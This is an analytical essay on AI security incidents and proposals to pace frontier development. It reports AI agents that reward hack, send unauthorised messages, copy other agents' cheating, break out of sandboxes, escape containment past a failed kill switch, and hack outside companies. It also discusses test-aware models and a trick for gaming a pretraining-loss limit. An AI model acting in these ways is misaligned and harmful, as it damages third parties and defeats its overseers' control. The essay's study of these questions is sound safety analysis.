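OpenAI has identified four causes of its models' misbehaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, so at least part of the problem came from the same process that OpenAI uses to make models more capable.

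OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. In a test it built afterwards, giving the models ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also hadn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on ExploitGym. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the current ones. Still, the company probably had the means to stop the attack but hadn't applied them to one of its most capable models.

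### OpenAI's response and the second pause

Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. He later said on a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new abilities. In its official account, OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot".

OpenAI restricted access to the main model. After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly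 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Competitors that skip monitoring can use those resources to improve their models.

OpenAI's new security measures failed within weeks. On September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and the kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A few days later, the company again stopped training its latest models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

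Other cases had come to light by then. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. These incidents did not appear to expose anything secret, and Altman said the Hugging Face incident was "still the most severe event we've seen".

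Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argues that the known escapes were a single cluster in May and June that involved the same few models and test procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, he also said the company now monitors all training runs and has moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training to safety. His explanation covers many of the incidents, but not the escape of September 20, which happened after these changes. The same summary mentions a breach of Australia's national health-care system. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report it, so at any given time there have probably been more incidents than the public knows about.

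### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By September 9, it had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

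Anthropic made the configuration mistake and had told the models that nothing was real, which partly excuses them. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that finds such evidence should stop and ask. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, after the first three, Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) notes that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and tightened its security.

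The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Because these incidents involved models from four developers, one company's carelessness can't fully explain them.

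Security experts in Axios's *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) offer a less alarming explanation, attributing the incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. The companies had also deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. Researchers interviewed in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) think that companies that relax safeguards could do more to isolate their test environments. They are right, and better isolation would probably have prevented most of the damage. But isolation is meant for cases where alignment fails, and in these incidents both failed together.

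### Amodei's forecast of severe damage

Amodei treats the July attack as a warning because he considers how misaligned a group of agents is separately from how capable it is. In September 2026, he wrote that he worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

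Capability may well grow fast enough to make this worth worrying about. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will handle tasks about three times as long after 6 months and ten times as long after 12. Going from 41 servers to the whole internet is a far larger increase. But an attack that spreads by itself can grow faster than the attacker's skill, because whatever works on one computer may work on millions like it. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a self-spreading attack in 2017, at about $10 billion, and Amodei's figure is at least twenty times as high.

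The word "persistent" is harder to justify. The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and their activity fell sharply on July 12, when a large share of their runs ended at once. A lasting botnet would have to survive after the developer switched its models off. The agents would also have to stay as misaligned as they were in July, even though companies are training newer models against this behaviour, and escape notice long enough to spread. OpenAI's monitoring should make that less likely, but the failed kill switch in September is a reason not to rely on it.

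All of this would have to happen in the same incident, so Amodei's dates look too early for a company that monitors its agents closely. They are less implausible for the industry as a whole, because OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon, and people can run those without monitoring. The forecast will also be hard to check, because Amodei wrote that such a group "could be capable" of this, and the absence of such an incident in 2027 would not prove him wrong.

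### How much newer models have improved

The best evidence against the forecast is that newer models misbehave less in tests. Anthropic put several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

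| Model | Scenarios with unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of nearly 13 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, within months of the incidents. Anthropic assesses the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If it recognised the test in 92% of scenarios and never misbehaved in those, but misbehaved in the other 8% at Mythos 5's rate of 39%, its overall rate would be 3.1%. The published result is therefore compatible with no improvement in how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

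That worst case probably overstates the problem. In Anthropic's separate audit, awareness of the test shaped the model's choices in 43% of scenarios. If the same was true here, and the model behaved perfectly in those scenarios, its rate in the other 57% would be about 5.4%, still seven times lower than Mythos 5's. Opus 5.5 also scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while apparently voicing less suspicion that it was being tested. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, though nobody can say how much.

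Progress has also been uneven, since GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol in the British institute's simulations. Even 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. The scenarios were designed to tempt the model, so that rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it would be high for any system with access to a company's passwords.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most such tests examine one agent at a time, but a group carried out the Hugging Face attack. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Preregistering an experiment means recording the plan before collecting the data, so that nobody can adjust the analysis to suit the results.

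Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which suggests that seeing the method matters more than seeing it rewarded. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Even if each agent rarely starts cheating, a large group is likely to include at least one that does, and the others may copy it. If each of 256 agents has an independent 2% chance of starting to cheat, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%. A company that tested agents one at a time would measure the 2% rate and might be surprised by how hundreds of them behaved together.

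Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a company, and Vaid's experiments don't show that attacks spread as easily as cheating does. But the July transcripts look similar, in that agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds joined because others were already doing it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which would help if it also makes them less willing to copy other agents' bad behaviour.

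### Why total harm can rise while the rate falls

Even a real and lasting fall in misbehaviour may not be enough, because the total also depends on how much people use the models and how much damage each failure does:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure.

The figures below are invented to show how total harm can grow even as the failure rate falls. Suppose the failure rate falls to a third of its previous level each year, which would be excellent progress. Meanwhile, use grows fourfold each year, and each failure does twice as much harm as the year before because agents are more capable and have access to more. Total harm is then multiplied by 4 × 2 / 3, or about 2.7, every year.

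| Year | Tasks per day | Failure rate | Failures per day | Harm per failure | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 40 million | 1 in 300,000 | 133 | $2,000 | $267,000 |
| 2 | 160 million | 1 in 900,000 | 178 | $4,000 | $711,000 |
| 3 | 640 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 237 | $8,000 | $1.9 million |

After three years, total harm is 19 times as high even though each task is 27 times safer. A developer could truthfully report better alignment every year while total harm kept rising.

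If use grew fourfold and the harm per failure grew a little more than threefold, together they would cancel out the near 13-fold improvement between the two Mythos models. Growth in use at this pace is realistic, since the running time of OpenAI's own agents more than tripled over the summer.

By the same formula, total harm falls tenfold if monitors stop 90% of failures before they do damage, and another tenfold if they stop 99%. Limiting what agents can access reduces the harm from each failure. These safeguards don't require solving alignment, but they have to improve as the models do, and the British tests suggest that monitoring is getting harder.

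An average can also miss the danger that worries Amodei most, a rare but catastrophic failure. If one task in a billion could fail in a way that caused $100 billion in damage, that would add $100 to the expected harm of every task, far more than all the small failures in the table combined. No company could measure a rate that low by testing, so published results would look the same with or without that risk.

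## Would slower development reduce the danger?

If safeguards have to improve as fast as models do, slowing model development is one way to help the safeguards keep up. Amodei made this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm this, not that companies stop training models. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on how people use the extra time and which other developers don't slow down.

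### What an extra year would be for

Amodei thinks researchers could not have made good use of a pause in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

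There is plenty to study. The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to study such questions by measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait, such as cheating, more common in a model. Developers who knew what caused cheating could remove that cause, instead of penalising whatever cheating their graders catch. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are among the paper's co-authors, so people at competing companies can already do this kind of work together.

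The figure of a year or two is a guess, because nobody knows how to solve the problem. But more time clearly has some value if researchers have useful experiments left to run.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

One objection is that progress in alignment has mostly come from progress in capabilities, so slowing capabilities would also slow alignment. Pachocki's two examples support this to some extent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became really useful only once language models were good enough to be worth steering, and chain-of-thought monitoring needed reasoning models.

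A simple model shows how much of Amodei's case survives. Let *K* be the level of capability at which models become critically dangerous, and *c* the amount of capability that developers add each year. Safety research gains *v* from each unit of new capability, and *u* each year from studying models that already exist. Models reach the critical level after *K*/*c* years, and by then

safety progress = *v* × *K* + *u* × *K*/*c*.

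The first term, the safety progress that comes from stronger models, is the same at any speed. The second term grows as development slows and *c* falls. Suppose *K* is 10, *v* is 0.6 and *u* is 3. If developers add 10 units of capability a year, they reach the critical level in one year with 6 + 3 = 9 units of safety progress. At half that speed, they reach it in two years with 6 + 6 = 12. Slowing down helps here even though most of the safety progress in the fast case came from stronger models.

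The objection holds only if *u* is close to zero, that is, if researchers learn almost nothing more from the models they have. That was roughly Amodei's view of 2023. It could become true again during a long halt, once researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing models, which is a reason to prefer slowing development to halting it.

Christiano and colleagues published their work on learning from human preferences, one of Pachocki's examples, in 2017, about five years before OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. They used simple games and simulated robots, which shows that some alignment ideas can come well before the models that need them. Chain-of-thought monitoring, another of his examples, did depend on a new capability, but better pretraining is now making it less reliable, so further progress can take away safety methods as well as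 provide them.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

*Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that lost three months could go from first place to last. Axios says that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, which gives investors and politicians their own reasons to resist a slowdown.

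The table below shows the problem for two companies, A and B. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, counting both profits and safety. A's number comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, both do best if both slow down. If A slows down and B doesn't, A loses its business and the world is hardly safer, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to A if B also slows down and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 3 if B slows down and 2 if B races. If *q* is the probability that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Slowing down is better only if *q* is above two thirds. Two companies that both want to slow down may therefore both race because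 neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

A joint slowdown is harder with more competitors. Suppose there are five companies, and any one of them can undermine it by racing. If company A thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to slow down, independently, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two thirds that A needs.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse than the situation in the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while the other slows down. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A and B would each race whatever they expected the other to do. Both would end up with 2, when they could have had 4 by both slowing down.

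If each AI company would slow down as long as the others did, they only need good reason to believe each other to slow down together. Someone would also have to punish cheating if companies would rather keep racing while the others slowed. Developers say publicly that they would slow down if the others did, but their critics suspect they would keep racing. This may also differ between companies, because one that is behind has more to gain from racing while the leader waits.

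### Checking that others have slowed down

Verification would help in both situations. In the table, reliable inspections let A raise its estimate of *q*. With five companies, if A's confidence in each competitor rises from 90% to 95%, the chance that all four slow down rises from 66% to 81%, well above the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose inspectors catch a cheating company with probability *d* and a regulator imposes a penalty of 2. The expected payoff from racing alone is now 5 − 2*d*, which is less than 4 if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats.

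Training runs are hard to verify from outside because a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are training a new model, running experiments or answering customers. A company can also improve a model without a large new run by using better methods or more reinforcement learning.

The world can't see what is happening inside AI companies, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. All three measurements depend on internal records, so independent evaluators inside Anthropic would monitor its figures. Otherwise, outsiders would have to take the company's word for them.

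Outside estimates of training compute can also be badly wrong. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed far more. An agreement that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of these models, and inspectors who relied on outside estimates would not have known.

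Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They might still miss a secret project, but the company would have to hide it from people who share its offices and systems. The same method would be much harder to use between countries, because a government can refuse to let inspectors in.

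### The case for speed

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still think slower development would make things worse. They have four main arguments.

One argument against slowing down is that people need stronger AI for defence, and Pachocki and Amodei both accept a version of it. Amodei wrote in November that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Waiting would be a mistake if attackers' models kept improving in the meantime. But a limit on training the next model wouldn't stop anyone from using the current one. In Project Glasswing, Claude found flaws much faster than people could check and patch them, so a stronger model that found more would mostly have added to the backlog. A model that writes and tests good patches would help more. Developers could give such a model to defenders first, as Anthropic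 did with Mythos Preview, without speeding up the development of its successor.

**Less careful developers may catch up.** According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-week delay by every American company would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, and the year or two Amodei hopes to gain would use up all of it.

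His plan therefore can't deliver its full benefit if the United States slows down alone. He responds that the United States should keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would make the lead last longer, and seek an agreement with China on AI safety. Slowing the leading companies might also slow the companies behind them, which learn from the leaders' published methods and from the answers the leaders' models give, but nobody knows by how much.

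The politics are not encouraging. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline would help after an accident, but it wouldn't limit the AI systems either country trains.

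**Slower development would also delay medical advances that could save lives.** Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would eventually save 10 million lives a year through better medicine. A one-year delay would then mean 10 million more deaths, or 0.125% of the world's 8 billion people. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points.

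For anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate that the risk is above 10%, an eighth of a point is a small reduction. For Jensen Huang, who puts the risk at zero, a slowdown would lose the 10 million lives without making anyone safer. A slowdown could also easily raise the risk by an eighth of a point if it let a less careful developer take the lead, and those lives would still be lost. Whether a slowdown is worth the lost benefits therefore depends largely on who would catch up.

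**Pausing large training runs could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities.** The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If companies stopped large training runs for a year but kept buying chips, their first run afterwards could use 3.3 times as much compute as the one they had put off. After a two-year pause, it could use 11 times as much. Researchers would also have found better methods during the pause. Capabilities might then catch up in one step, with no intermediate models for testers to learn from.

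Something similar may have happened already. According to gw's account of OpenAI's loss curve, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then made up the lost progress within months. Such rapid catch-up is a strong argument against a halt that ends on a fixed date. It is a much weaker argument against limits that rise in small steps, because companies would keep training intermediate models and testers could examine each one. Companies that expected limits to last would also have less reason to buy so many chips.

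### What the developers propose

Amodei's September plan had three steps, though he didn't insist on their order. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

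In November he added five principles for American legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
- **Embedded evaluators:** the law would require companies to accept them.
- **Speed limits:** a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
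- **Pacing:** the government could block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period directly targets recursive self-improvement, and its effect would grow as development sped up. The table shows how fast a company would progress, relative to its speed without a wait, if it had to leave each new model idle before starting work on the next.

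| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

These figures exaggerate the effect, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But they show why the idea suits Amodei's concern. The wait would slow a company fairly little while its models are half a year apart, but a great deal if AI starts producing a new generation every month.

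Altman and Brockman proposed thresholds that would limit capability instead of time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A capability limit has the advantage of not expiring before the safeguards are ready, but it requires a trustworthy measure of capability, which a waiting period largely doesn't.

All these proposals assume that people can make AI safe if they have enough time and can see what companies are doing. None would help much if alignment turned out to be impossible.

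The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, is much more limited. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works, and a board committee should oversee all the reports.

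None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop a model. Amodei wrote that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The third layer does, but it does not require that outside auditors have the continuous access he wants. The accord creates no legal obligations, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The most useful provision for controlling the pace of development may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards, because competitors who want to slow down together need somewhere to discuss it.

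### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

Pachocki's proposal from November is the most concrete suggestion for where to set a capability limit. Companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify that.

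Loss has advantages as a basis for limits. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can forecast it, so they would know whether a planned model would exceed the limit before they paid for a large training run. It also doesn't depend on written reasoning, since letting a model write out a chain of thought doesn't reduce its perplexity, as overfeed.news notes in its summary of Pachocki's post. A low loss therefore reflects what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors nothing to read. For that reason, loss suits a limit that depends on monitoring better than its critics tend to acknowledge.

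In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one. The first is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's own capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
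| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

The second drawback is that companies could cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if a Z appears in the test text, however capable the model is.

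A less obvious trick would be enough to evade a limit on loss. Suppose a model reserves a tenth of its probability at every step for a symbol that never occurs in the text. The probability of every real token falls by a tenth, which adds −log 0.9, about 0.105, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.81 and appear weaker than the one that solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The relative probabilities of real tokens would not change. An inspector with access to the model could easily detect this, but might not detect a subtler version, so a limit on loss also depends on having evaluators inside the company.

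Kaplan's third drawback is that if a limit on pretraining stopped companies from lowering their models' loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that most often teaches models to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also reports Kaplan's point that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

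In Ivanov's comparison of 19 downloadable reasoning models released over 18 months, capability scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. A fixed limit on loss would still have allowed the first kind of progress, so it would have cut the overall pace by about half at most, with a 95% confidence interval of about a quarter to about two thirds.

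He is far from certain that this applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit made them concentrate on everything except pretraining. But even half speed would be a large change, because progress that now takes a year would take two. That would provide the kind of extra time Amodei is asking for. The limit could be worth having even if companies found ways around it, as long as they did not use the most dangerous ones.

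Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover capabilities gained through reinforcement learning, which loss misses. However, they are harder to measure precisely than loss. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions, and a model that recognises a test could hide its ability to evade monitors. A company under pressure could argue for months about whether it had crossed a threshold based on these measures. Loss is still a poorer guide to danger, so using several measures together makes sense if the companies decide beforehand what to do when the measures conflict.

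### What has slowed so far

The clearest voluntary slowdown is Anthropic's. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said it was not a response to a particular incident. The company wants to improve its models' alignment and their security against theft, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

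Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it could test that model further. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports the same waiting period, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for legislation.

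Moving staff may matter more than the delay, because it directly increases the effort that goes into safety. The delay is modest. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time. Even if the company got no work done for six weeks of the year, but otherwise progressed at twice its old rate, as METR estimated, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in that year as it used to.

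Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because competitors are close. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind, though shares move for many reasons. The delay is a small test of whether a leading company can slow down before its competitors do without losing too much.

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice since July, but it did so after security failures, not as part of an agreed slowdown. It has also begun a pilot with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as a step towards embedded evaluations. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have continued to update their models frequently. The companies have not yet agreed on a common limit, how to measure it or who would enforce it.
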